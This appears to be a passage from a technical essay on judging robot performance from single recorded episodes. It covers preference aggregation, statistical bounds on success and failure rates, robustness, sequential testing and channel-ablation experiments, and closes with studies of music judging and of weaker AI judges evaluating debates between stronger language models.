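The slow placement wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The tap wins 40% of its comparisons with the slow placement and 100% with the bang, for an average of 70%. If each pair appears equally often, the preference model that Christiano and colleagues used to train robots will rank the three by these averages and put the tap first, even though 60% of the raters prefer the slow placement to it. If the raters had never seen the bang, the slow placement would have come first.

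*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that this is a general property of ordinary preference learning. It calls unrecorded influences on people's answers, such as different goals, "hidden context". When hidden context is present, the learned scores follow the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the alternatives. The paper proposes learning a range of possible scores for each option instead of one number, because a wide range can be a sign of hidden context.

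RoboArena's ranking method allows for differences between groups of tasks, because a policy may do well on some and badly on others. It infers these groups from the preferences alone, so a group could also reflect evaluators with similar tastes. Either way, the method produces a single ranking of the policies for everyone.

Researchers can't always tell from the votes alone why raters disagree. A 60–40 split between two behaviors might mean that 60% of raters always prefer the first, or that every rater finds the choice difficult and picks the first 60% of the time. If the raters have different criteria, robots could satisfy more people by asking each owner what they want, but this wouldn't help if every rater is equally torn, because there are no separate groups to satisfy. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by asking the same raters again, but not from a dataset with only one answer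 from each anonymous rater.

Another option is to make the criterion explicit and adjustable. RoboGrade starts at 5 for a completed task and deducts 0.5 for minor harm, 2 for severe harm, 0.5 for one or two retries and 1 for three or more. A success with three retries scores 4, and a success with one light bump scores 4.5. If the owner of the glass raised the deduction for minor harm to 1.5, the episode with the bump would score 3.5 and rank below the one with three retries. Navasardyan and colleagues chose the standard deductions using human feedback, but acknowledge that the right weights may vary between applications.

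## What can one recorded attempt show about a robot's reliability?

A robot's reliability is how often it would succeed if it repeated a task under the same conditions. This rate is a property of the policy, and a single episode provides only one outcome. Raters therefore can't tell the rate from one episode, even if they agree on a success criterion and have the episode's full state.

Suppose one policy inserts a plug 99% of the time and another does so 50% of the time. When the second policy succeeds, it may follow the same path as the first, with the same contacts and the same force at every moment. The recordings would then be identical, so no camera or force sensor could reveal which policy produced them.

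The success is still weak evidence, since the better policy succeeds more often. If the two policies were equally likely at the start, one success raises the probability that the robot is running the better one from 50% to

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50) = 66%

Five successes in a row would raise the probability that the robot is running the better policy to 97%. A single failure instead would lower it to 2%, because the better policy fails only once in 100 attempts.

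### What a run of successes establishes

Usually nobody knows the candidate rates in advance, so testers calculate which success rates are compatible with the results. A policy with success rate p succeeds in all of n independent trials with probability pⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

After one success in one trial, the 95% lower confidence bound on the robot's success rate is 5%. A policy that fails 19 times in 20 would still pass a single trial 5% of the time, which is just often enough that the result doesn't rule it out at that confidence level.

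| Trials, all successful | One-sided 95% lower bound | Lower end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 83.2% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| 300 | 99.0% | 98.8% |

The two-sided interval starts lower because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. By that standard, a policy that succeeds in all 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of about one in six.

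Many robot tests are small. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 learning-based methods for multi-fingered robot hands. Of the 89 papers that tested a real robot, 19 didn't say how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that gave a number for each task or condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15. If a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 40% to 89%.

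Comparing two policies takes many more trials, because both results are uncertain. The usual formula for the number of trials per policy is

n = [1.96 · √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and m is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 60% and 70%, n is about 356, or 712 trials in total.

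Testers can reduce the number of trials needed by starting both policies from the same positions and comparing the results pair by pair. The number of pairs needed then depends on how often the policies disagree, meaning one succeeds where the other fails. Abuelsamen calculates that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 pairs if the policies disagree on 30% of them. At the same rate of disagreement, a 10-point difference would take about 233 pairs. But the 30% is an assumption, and the robot-hand literature doesn't report the real figure.

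### Failures too rare to count

When failures are costly, testers often want to show that the failure rate f is below some limit. The simplest test runs n trials and passes the policy only if none fails. A policy whose failure rate is exactly f gets through with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To keep this probability at or below 1 − C, where C is the required confidence, the test needs

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − f)

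trials. For a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, this is ln(0.10) / ln(0.95) = 44.9, so 45 trials without a failure are enough. If one trial fails, the tester needs 77 trials in total to support the same claim.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses exact bounds of this kind to decide whether to accept a policy from an outside supplier. It counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or breaks a safety limit. If it counted only safety violations, a policy could get a perfect record by ending every episode immediately.

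For small failure rates, the formula is close to n = 3 / f at 95% confidence, so the number of trials grows as the failures get rarer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied it to self-driving cars for the research organization RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher, the cars would have to drive

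ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and measuring the rate of those crashes takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are common enough that a few million miles without one could be informative.

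In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing list post, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure "just silly" because nothing limits the fleet to 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A larger fleet shortens the time but doesn't reduce the miles required. It also puts 100,000 cars on the road before anyone knows their fatality rate, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what testing could establish before the cars went on sale.

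A different objection is that mileage is never the only evidence. Jones's post quotes a reply from Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability. Strigini accepts the RAND conclusion for anyone who knows only how far the cars have driven without an accident. But he argues that any company developing a car takes many precautions, which justify some confidence before the first mile. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which Strigini co-wrote, therefore works out how much driving adds to that earlier confidence. It uses Bayesian inference, which updates a probability as evidence arrives, and makes cautious assumptions wherever the earlier evidence is vague.

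A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose design reviews and laboratory tests make engineers 90% confident that a plug-inserting policy fails at most once in 1,000 attempts. They want to be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time. The cautious assumption places the remaining 10% of the probability right at a 5% failure rate, since a worse policy would fail sooner and be easier to catch. After n attempts without a failure, the odds in the policy's favor are at least

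(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.999 / 0.95)ⁿ

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after 15 attempts. If the engineers had started with only 50% confidence, they would have needed 59 attempts, the same number the zero-failure formula gives for 95% confidence.

The same reasoning is less useful for road deaths. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that their car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, and believe that otherwise it equals the human rate. They would need about 76 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. Driving that far without a death would raise the engineers' confidence from 90% to 90.1%.

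Strigini and Bev Littlewood had reached a similar conclusion about commercial aircraft in 1993. For a target of one accident in a billion hours, the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to earlier confidence. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues conclude that some targets will stay too high to verify in practice, although limited prior knowledge can support useful, cautious claims. The approach therefore relies heavily on the earlier evidence, and the 95% is unjustified if the engineers' 90% was.

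### Repeated conditions and changed conditions

All these calculations assume that the system and its conditions stay the same, which Strigini acknowledges is usually false. For example, developers update a car's software during testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, accounted for such updates when they studied how often human drivers took over from Waymo's self-driving cars during 51 months of public road tests.

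*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes. A policy can be very reliable without being robust. If a robot inserts a black plug 10,000 times under the same lamp, the results narrow the interval for its success rate with that plug and lamp, but they provide no direct evidence about a white plug in daylight.

In *PhAIL*, a test in which robots move objects from one bin to another, Arkhangelskiy (2026) compared four policies and sometimes moved the outside camera or the receiving bin. When the camera and the receiving bin were on opposite sides of the workspace, the other bin partly blocked the camera's view of the receiving bin.

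| Policy | Completion rate, camera and receiving bin on the same side | Completion rate, opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 57.8% | 35.6% |
| OpenPI | 51.1% | 45.0% |
| ACT | 35.6% | 31.6% |
| SmolVLA | 12.1% | 9.5% |

GR00T came first in one arrangement and second in the other. The figures for the top two policies are each based on about 60 to 70 episodes, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but GR00T's 22-point drop is much larger than its lead. Repeating the test in only the first arrangement would not have revealed the drop, however many times it was run.

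Larger changes to the scene can reduce a robot's success rate more. Abuelsamen cites a benchmark called The Colosseum, in which changing one feature of the scene lowered the success rate by a third to a half, and changing all the features at once lowered it by more than three quarters.

GS and colleagues test the two properties separately. They first run the policy without added noise and reject it if it fails. They then add noise to what it senses and how it moves, and calculate a separate bound on the failure rate at each noise level. Five levels of each kind of noise would give 25 combinations, and 45 failure-free trials for each would take 1,125 trials. The results would still cover only the kinds of noise the testers thought to include.

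### When trials depend on each other

The formulas also assume that the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't help predict another. In practice, a slightly misplaced camera or a worn gripper pad may affect a whole afternoon of trials. If trials come in batches of m, and results within a batch have correlation ρ, then N trials are worth roughly

N / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

independent ones. Suppose a robot succeeds in 20 of 20 trials, run in four batches of five with a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about seven independent trials, and the two-sided interval for the success rate starts near 59% instead of 83%. In an extreme case, a simulator that restarts from the same state with the same random numbers produces the same episode every time, so a hundred runs are worth one.

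Each PhAIL episode contained several placements, which shared a starting arrangement and camera view. Arkhangelskiy estimated that the roughly 4.4 placements in an episode carried about as much information for the main statistical test as two independent ones. PhAIL resamples whole episodes to compute confidence intervals, because treating every placement as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

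Dependence matters even more when a robot works without interruption. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a framework for simulating factory work, gives the chance of completing 20 independent jobs in a row as 0.95²⁰ = 36% for a robot that succeeds at 95% of single jobs and 0.99²⁰ = 82% for one that succeeds at 99%. But a part the robot drops during one job may block the next, and small placement errors can add up.

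The average success rate isn't enough to predict long runs in such cases. A robot might work perfectly on 95% of days and fail at every job on the other 5%, perhaps because its camera sometimes starts up out of focus. It would also succeed at 95% of jobs overall, but it would complete 20 in a row on 95% of days. Someone who saw recordings from only one good day would learn nothing about the bad days.

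GS and colleagues avoid this problem by resetting the simulator before each episode and drawing a new starting state and new noise. This makes the zero-failure formula valid, but the result applies to fresh starts, not to a full working day.

### Getting more information from each episode

The two plug-inserting policies at the start of this section were a worst case because their successes looked exactly alike. In practice, a less reliable policy's successes may be closer to failure. If so, a sensor that measures how close each success came to failure can improve an estimate of reliability without more trials.

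Each finger must press the 1 kg metal block from earlier with at least 9.8 N. Suppose a robot lifts it successfully 20 times, and fingertip sensors record an average grip of 15 N with a standard deviation of 2 N. The required force is 2.6 standard deviations below the average, so if grip forces follow a bell curve, about 0.5% of lifts will fall short. Twenty lifts give only estimates of the average and spread, but even allowing for this, the slip rate is below about 4% with 95% confidence. The 20 successes alone, without the force readings, would show only that it is below 14% with the same confidence.

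A video of rigid fingers on a rigid block would not be enough for this calculation, so here the force sensor adds information about reliability. The estimate depends on the bell curve still fitting the data far from the average, where there are few or no measurements to check it. It also covers only slips caused by a weak grip, not other failures such as missing the block.

Near-misses can be informative for the same reason. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks, automatically records errors such as collisions and grasps of the wrong object, even in episodes that end in success, and gives partial credit for completed steps. On the hardest tasks, the policies GR00T N1.6 and π0 never succeeded, but their average scores were 0.12 and 0.09 out of 1. These scores aren't always comparable between tasks, because complex tasks have more steps on which a failed attempt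 can earn credit. For the best policy, π0.5, success fell from 29.7% on simple tasks to 13.5% on complex ones, while the average score rose from 0.39 to 0.44.

### Stopping a test early

Partial credit can also shorten a comparison between policies, especially if testers check the results as they arrive. They can't simply repeat an ordinary statistical test after every trial and stop when it looks convincing, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a test, N-SCORE, that allows continuous checking. It keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one per policy, the tester multiplies the evidence by

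1 + ξ · (new policy's score − old policy's score)

Scores run from 0 to 1. The weight ξ, also between 0 and 1, determines how much each pair counts, and the method sets it using only earlier trials. When the evidence reaches 20, the tester stops and concludes that the new policy is better. If the new policy is no better, the multiplier averages at most 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance of the evidence ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

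With ξ = 0.5, a pair of attempts scored 0.8 and 0.4 multiplies the evidence by 1.2, and 17 such pairs in a row are enough to stop testing. Under pass-or-fail scoring, both attempts might count as failures, which would leave the evidence unchanged. Partial credit produces fewer ties, so more trials contribute evidence.

Snyder and colleagues applied several tests to existing results for five real and five simulated tasks. The table gives the total each test used, counting the full allowance of trials when a test reached no decision.

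| Scoring and test | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 500 | 2,000 |
| Pass or fail, best sequential test (STEP) | 376 | 1,280 |
| Partial credit, N-SCORE | 286 | 598 |
| Partial credit, earlier general method (WSR) | 260 | 604 |

On the real robot, the two tests with partial credit saved about 45% of the trials. The largest differences were in simulation, where the fruit-separating task took 18 trials per policy with partial credit and 77 with pass-or-fail scoring. N-SCORE was no better than the earlier method on these tasks, so the savings came from the scoring and the early stopping. On one real task and one simulated task, no test reached a decision within the trial limit. All the tests require independent trials.

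Partial credit measures something slightly different from pass or fail. Suppose one policy always completes five of six steps, and another completes all six 70% of the time and none otherwise. The first has the higher average score (0.83 against 0.70) but never finishes the task. Testers who care about finished tasks would choose the second, so they need to decide what each step is worth before they use the faster partial-credit test.

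### Time-to-success curves

PhAIL uses time instead of partial credit. For each policy, Arkhangelskiy plots the share of placements completed within t seconds, so the curve shows the success rate for any time limit. A fast policy's curve rises early. If a policy loses objects outside the workspace or has to be stopped for safety, its curve levels off below 100%.

The test for a difference between two policies takes the largest vertical gap between their curves for each of four objects and averages the four gaps. It detected the difference between GR00T and ACT at least 80% of the time with 25 episodes per object, and between OpenPI and ACT with 30. Comparing success within 30 or 60 seconds didn't reach 80% for either pair. None of these tests could distinguish OpenPI from GR00T. These rates come from resampling about 35 episodes per object, so they show how often the tests would detect differences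 as large as those in the sample. The real differences may be larger or smaller.

PhAIL claims to need about 30 times less data than a pass-or-fail test, which it says would require 600 to 1,500 matched pairs per object to detect a five-point difference. But the paper's formula gives only about 312 to 783 pairs. The two tests also measure different things, since the curves of two policies can differ widely even when their success rates at a given time limit are equal.

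Two policies' curves may cross, so a difference between them doesn't establish which policy is better. ACT was the most likely to beat a human operator's time on a placement, at 13%, compared with about 10% for OpenPI and GR00T. But it averaged 101 seconds per placement, with a cap of 240 seconds, compared with about 77 for the other two. Someone who needs a few quick placements might prefer ACT, but someone emptying a full bin would prefer one of the others.

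### Restarting an episode in a simulator

Unlike a sensor, a simulator can return to a saved moment and let the policy try again. Suppose a robot has lined up a plug with a socket. A tester can save the full state and run the policy from there 1,000 times, each time shifting the plug by up to a millimeter and slightly changing the friction. If the policy succeeds 970 times, its success rate under these variations is 97%, give or take about one percentage point. If it succeeds 400 times, the recorded success was lucky.

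Testing a policy under different conditions requires the policy itself, not just a recording of its actions. Yang and colleagues run policies under different lighting, backgrounds, camera positions and object positions, then train a neural network to estimate which of these conditions are associated with success. This shifts the question from reliability toward robustness, but the tester still has to choose how much to vary the conditions. If plugs in the factory are often two millimeters out of position, a test that moves them by up to one millimeter will overestimate the success rate.

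More reruns also can't correct an error in the simulator, such as the false contacts described earlier. They only narrow the interval around the wrong success rate. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 trials of the same task on a real arm. A million simulated trials might have given a precise success rate of 12%, and anyone who relied on it would have rejected a policy that works on the real arm.

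Testers can measure this error by running some trials both in simulation and on the real robot from matching starting positions. Abuelsamen, Badithela and colleagues used such pairs to correct simulated results. They report that they needed up to a quarter fewer real trials when the paired outcomes were closely correlated, but no fewer when the correlation was near zero.

An attempt recorded on a real robot is harder to restart, because the tester has to rebuild the scene in a simulator and guess whatever the recording left out, such as friction or the exact depth of the plug. Better sensors would narrow these guesses, so a force trace may help with the rebuilding even if it wasn't needed to judge the original attempt.

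### Harm that appears after the recording ends

Some consequences of an episode appear only after any recording of it has ended. A robot may put a glass on a shelf hard enough to start a crack, and the glass may break in the dishwasher a week later. At the end of the recording, the glass looks intact and is in the right place. A force trace could show an unusually hard impact and prompt someone to inspect the glass, but whether it breaks also depends on what happens to it afterward.

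Wear is difficult to detect because each attempt causes so little of it. Suppose the metal contacts in a socket have a protective coating 0.8 micrometers thick, and each slightly tilted insertion scrapes off 0.02 micrometers. After 40 such insertions, the coating is gone and the connection may start to fail. A tester who ran 45 trials, each with a new socket, would see no failures and could claim with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. That claim would be correct for new sockets but would badly underestimate the failure rate of a socket in daily use.

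Resetting the scene between trials makes them independent, but it also removes harm that would carry over from one trial to the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* leaves the scene as each job left it and counts completed and failed jobs over runs that can last for hours. The failure count would include a later job blocked by a misplaced part, but the paper has not yet compared policies this way. In simulation, a test can reveal wear only if the simulator models it. On a real robot, testers would have to keep using the same sockets and inspect them at intervals, long after anyone had judged the individual insertions.

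## How would an experiment separate missing information from hard judgment?

To find out why judges misjudge single episodes, experimenters can keep the episodes fixed and vary the information judges receive, their training, and the standard they apply. Each change should reduce a different kind of error. The core of the experiment is a channel ablation, which removes some of the information judges receive. Runeson and Frykholm ran an early one in which a person lifting a box appeared only as patches of light.

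### A design for plug insertions

Suppose a robot has to push a plug into a socket until a hidden latch engages. (The numbers here are invented.) Experimenters record 200 attempts with a front camera, a side camera, a wrist force sensor and a microphone. The latch engages in exactly half of the attempts, so random guessing would be right about half the time. After each recording ends, a technician pulls on the plug with a spring scale, and the plug comes out only if the latch didn't engage. The experimenters therefore learn the outcome without using the recordings that the judges will get.

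Fifty people then judge the attempts under five conditions:

- the front video alone
- the front video and the side video
- the front video and the force trace
- the front video and the sound
- a full replay, with both videos, the force trace and the sound synchronized

Each person judges all 200 episodes once, 40 under each condition. The experimenters divide the episodes into five blocks and the people into five groups of ten, then rotate the conditions across the groups. One group gets the first block as front video alone, another gets it as front and side video together, and so on. Every episode then receives ten judgments under each condition, and every condition receives 2,000 judgments. Nobody judges the same episode twice, because someone who had already seen its force trace might remember the answer when judging the video.

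The experimenters repeat this with eight sets of 50 people, each under a different combination of three conditions. Half of the sets first practice on 50 other episodes and learn the true outcome after each one. Half receive a written criterion, such as "the plug must stay in under a pull of 20 N". Half have 20 seconds per episode, and the others can replay it for as long as they like. In total, 400 people make 80,000 judgments, or 200 each. At 30 seconds per judgment, each person would work for about 100 minutes.

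The judges answer three questions about each episode. The first is whether the latch engaged, which has a right answer. The second asks them to rate the insertion from 1 to 5. There is no right answer for this rating, so the experimenters can measure only how well the judges agree. For the third, the judges estimate how many of the robot's next 100 attempts would succeed. To check these estimates, the experimenters need episodes from several policies and must run each policy many more times.

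### How precise are 2,000 judgments?

If a share p of n independent judgments is correct, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.70 and n = 2,000, this is √(0.21 / 2,000) = 0.010, or about one percentage point. But the 2,000 judgments aren't independent. Some episodes are hard for everyone, and some judges are better than others. If each episode receives a judgments per condition and each judge gives b, the judgments are worth roughly

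n / [1 + (a − 1) · ρₑ + (b − 1) · ρⱼ]

independent ones, where ρₑ is the correlation between judgments of the same episode and ρⱼ the correlation between judgments by the same person. The table assumes ρₑ = 0.3 and ρⱼ = 0.02.

| 2,000 judgments in one condition | Worth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2,000 | 1.0 point |
| 200 episodes, 50 judges giving 40 each | 446 | 2.2 points |
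| 200 episodes, 10 judges giving 200 each | 260 | 2.8 points |

In the last row's design, each person works under only one condition. This prevents people from learning something from the force traces that helps them with later videos, but each condition then has fewer people.

More judges can't make up for too few episodes. Even with unlimited judges, the standard error for these 200 episodes wouldn't fall below 1.8 points. The problem is worse with AI judges, because asking one model about each episode ten times gives 2,000 answers, but the model may make the same mistake about an episode each time.

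Comparisons between conditions are more precise than you would expect from these figures, because the same episodes appear in every condition and their difficulty partly cancels out. The experimenters can calculate how much the force trace improves accuracy on each episode, then divide the standard deviation of these gains by the square root of the number of episodes to get the standard error of the average gain. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is 30/√200 = 2.1 points. An eight-point gain would be clear, but a two-point gain would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Detecting a two-point gain with 80% probability would take nearly 1,800 episodes.

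### The pattern each cause predicts

| Cause | Missing channel added | Training, cropping or more time | Written criterion | More episodes of the same policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel loss | Accuracy rises | Accuracy stalls at the channel's limit | No change | No change |
| Judge error | Accuracy may rise if the new evidence is easier to read | Accuracy rises | Little change, unless it directs attention | No change |
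| Differing criteria | Judges may agree on the facts but not on the rating | Little change | Agreement rises | No change |
| Uncertainty about the policy | Little change | Little change | No change | Estimates approach the true success rate |

Adding a channel can reduce both channel loss and judge error, so a gain from the force trace doesn't prove that the video lacked the answer. The experimenters also need to know how far better judging could raise accuracy on the video alone. Suppose they get these results:

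| Judges | Front video | Front video and force trace |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people, 20 seconds | 62% | 80% |
| Trained people, unlimited time | 66% | 93% |
| Network trained on other recordings | 69% | 95% |

The network's error rate was 31%, so information missing from the video accounts for at most 31 of the 38 points of error among untrained people. Training, extra time and a network all left accuracy below 70%, while the force trace raised it above 90%. Missing information is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the 31 points.

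Experimenters can get firmer evidence by creating some episodes in which the video cannot contain the answer. They could secretly remove the latch from the socket before randomly chosen attempts. If the robot's arm is stiff enough, the plug follows the same path to the same depth with or without the latch. Judges with only the silent video should then score 50%. A higher score would mean that something else revealed the answer, such as a technician reacting in the background. Including a few obvious failures, such as a plug that falls on the table, would show whether the judges are paying attention.

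Another useful control is to attach the force trace from one episode to the video of another without telling the judges. If accuracy is the same with true and swapped traces, the judges aren't using the force data. Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested how much their network for robot touch and vision retained about the forces on the fingertips. The average error of the force estimates was 0.18 with matching data and 0.58 with data shuffled between moments of the same task.

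### When an added channel doesn't help

Adding a channel can overload judges or distract them from better evidence. In *Chain-of-Modality*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave AI models recordings of people pressing a cube, inserting a plug, drumming and opening a bottle. The recordings combined video with fingertip positions and either muscle signals or sound. The models had to list the exact actions and settings, such as how hard the person gripped. They were never completely right from the video alone, averaged 17% when they received all the channels at once, and reached 60% when they analyzed the channels one after another.

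The recordings were the same in both cases, so the 43-point difference was judge error. The researchers noticed that the models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, often ignored an input or looked for information in the wrong one. Newer models may handle mixed inputs better, but an experimenter who had tried only the combined version here would have badly underestimated the information in the extra channels.

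The best format also varies between judges. In one task from *VisForce* (2026), a robot policy succeeded 20% of the time both without force data and with forces added as numbers to its other readings. It succeeded 65% of the time when researchers drew the same forces on the camera image at the fingertips. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), by contrast, GPT-6 Astra made better use of forces written as text than of images from touch sensors. These experiments tested control, not judging, but they are a good reason to try several formats before concluding that a channel is useless.

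People don't necessarily find an extra channel burdensome. In *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me* (2026), 15 people operated a robot hand remotely, with three attempts under each condition. They succeeded in 7 of 45 attempts without a force display, 14 with a colored force map, and 16 with force arrows, and they rated the work as less demanding with either display. But they dropped the object more often with the arrows (23 attempts) than with the map (15) or no display (18).

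If adding a channel of data doesn't improve a model's judgments, training a separate network on that channel can help check whether it lacks useful information. Pathak and Krishna used classifiers this way when small AI models made poor use of force data. But the network may also fail because it had too few examples or an unsuitable design. In Wang and colleagues' RoboTacDex experiments, additional camera views didn't help two humanoid-robot policies that had no mechanism for matching the views. A third policy was already doing well on simple tasks with one view, so it had little room to improve.

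### Where the right answers come from

The experiment must establish the true outcomes without relying on a sensor under test. Suppose the experimenters used the wrist sensor to decide whether the latch engaged, and it was wrong in 5% of episodes. A judge who repeated the sensor's result every time would score 100%, while a judge who knew every true outcome would score 95%. The experiment would overstate the value of the force trace and count some correct judgments from video as errors.

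Jin and colleagues' comparison of touch with a wrist camera has this problem because the touch pads supplied the labels. Jin and colleagues also excluded moments when the pads' signals were ambiguous, such as when the gripper was closed but the pads barely responded. A camera may have been most useful in those moments. The camera's score of about 92% is also less impressive because contact was so common that predicting from its frequency alone scored 81.4%.

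A human label can cause the same problem if the person who assigned it relied on one of the channels. For example, if an operator labeled the outcome by listening for a click, judges who hear the sound would have an advantage. The plug experiment avoids this by using a pull test after the recording ends. In a simulator, the outcome and the full replay both come from the simulated state. That is acceptable for testing whether people can read a complete record, but it can't show how well a real force sensor would work.

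### The value of a channel depends on the others

Suppose the experimenters add a condition with both the side video and the force trace, but no sound, and get these results from untrained people:

| Camera views | Without force | With force |
|---|---|---|
| Front only | 62% | 80% |
| Front and side | 70% | 82% |

The side view adds eight points for someone who has only the front video, but only two for someone who also has the force trace. The force trace adds 18 points with one view and 12 with two. Averaging over both orders of adding them assigns five points to the side view and 15 to the force trace, which add up to the full 20-point gain. But someone choosing a first upgrade for a robot with one camera should compare the gains of eight and 18 points. If the robot already has a force sensor, the side view would add only two points, which may not justify another camera.

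Channels overlap in this example, but one channel can also make another more useful. In a cube-picking test from *Dex-X* (2026), a robot succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts with neither vision nor touch, 11 with vision alone, 14 with touch alone, and 28 with both. Touch added 6 successes without vision and 17 with it. Similarly, a judge might need the video to know which part of a force trace records the insertion.

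The value of a channel also varies between tasks, so an average over a mixed set can hide a channel that matters a great deal for a few of them. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) tested adding touch when a wrist camera was already on. Successes rose from 15 to 19 out of 30 on one task and stayed at 15 out of 25 on another. With so few attempts, even the gain of four could be due to chance.

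### Judging musicians by sight or sound

Music researchers have studied how people judge a physical skill by removing the sound or the picture from recordings. Tsay (2013) found that people identified the winners of music competitions better from silent video than from sound alone or from video with sound. In *When eyes outvote ears*, Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez (2026) repeated the test with 104 people and clips from four violin competitions. They matched the musical passage and camera angle within each competition, and nobody received the same picture or soundtrack twice. Each clip came from a group of three violinists, one of whom had won.

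Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, had already tested how much the result depends on the clips. They first reused Tsay's clips, then chose new ones, and finally paired winners with musicians eliminated in earlier rounds.

| Clips | Chance | Silent video | Sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
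| Vogt and colleagues, 4 groups of three | 33% | 50.5% | 35.1% | 38.0% |
| Mehr and colleagues, 9 of Tsay's groups of three | 33% | 38.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, 10 new pairs | 50% | 51.1% | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| Mehr and colleagues, 5 pairs with a larger gap in quality | 50% | 45.2% | 68.4% | 63.6% |

In Vogt and colleagues' test, adding sound to the video lowered accuracy by 12.5 points. If that drop is real, it is judge error, because the judges still had the video. People as a group did no better than chance from sound alone, but their listening ability and their experience with the violin or viola predicted how well they did, so the sound probably contained evidence that many of them missed.

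In Mehr and colleagues' last test, sound was the most useful channel, and participants who watched silent video did no better than guessing. Each of their tests had between 150 and 375 participants but at most ten sets of performers. With so many participants, each test gave a precise result for its few clips, but the result changed with different clips.

The juries' verdicts may also be a poor measure of musical quality, because the jurors presumably watched the performances too. If a violinist's confident movements influenced the jury, silent video would help people predict the winner without showing who played better. The experiment can measure how well each channel predicts the jury's verdict, but testing musical quality would require an independent standard, perhaps a second jury that only listened.

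### Missing text and weaker judges

Researchers studying how people could supervise more capable AI systems have compared missing information with limited ability in experiments on text. In many of these experiments, AI models debate by arguing for opposing answers, and a judge picks one. The judge may need help because of an information gap, such as not having read the relevant document, or a capability gap, such as failing to follow the reasoning despite having all the material. These gaps correspond roughly to channel loss and judge error, respectively.

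Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of gap on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three reading tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, but software confirmed that their quotations were genuine. In the other six tasks, the judge had the same material as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

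Debate helped mainly when the judges couldn't read the article. In that case, every judge except the weakest did better after a debate than when answering alone. But all the judges did best when they could read the article themselves, so the arguments only partly replaced the missing information.

When the judge had all the material, the results were mixed. Debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), but its effect on Gemini 1.0 Pro wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.1). The weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, did worse with debate on the text-only tasks.

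The two groups of tasks also differ in subject and difficulty, so the missing article may not explain the whole contrast. GPQA, a set of very hard questions, appeared in both groups, once with an explanatory article for the debaters and once without. Comparing those two results is closer to a channel ablation than comparing different tasks.

Later work shows that a critic can help judges even without an information gap. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave weaker AI judges a problem and a stronger model's proposed solution. In one condition the stronger model only defended its solution, and in the other a critic also assessed it. The critic improved the judges' verdicts for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs correct and incorrect solutions equally. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening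 statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

In the three critic-judge pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking after seeing the critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A useful critic resembles a crop around the important part of a video, since both direct the judge to evidence it already had.

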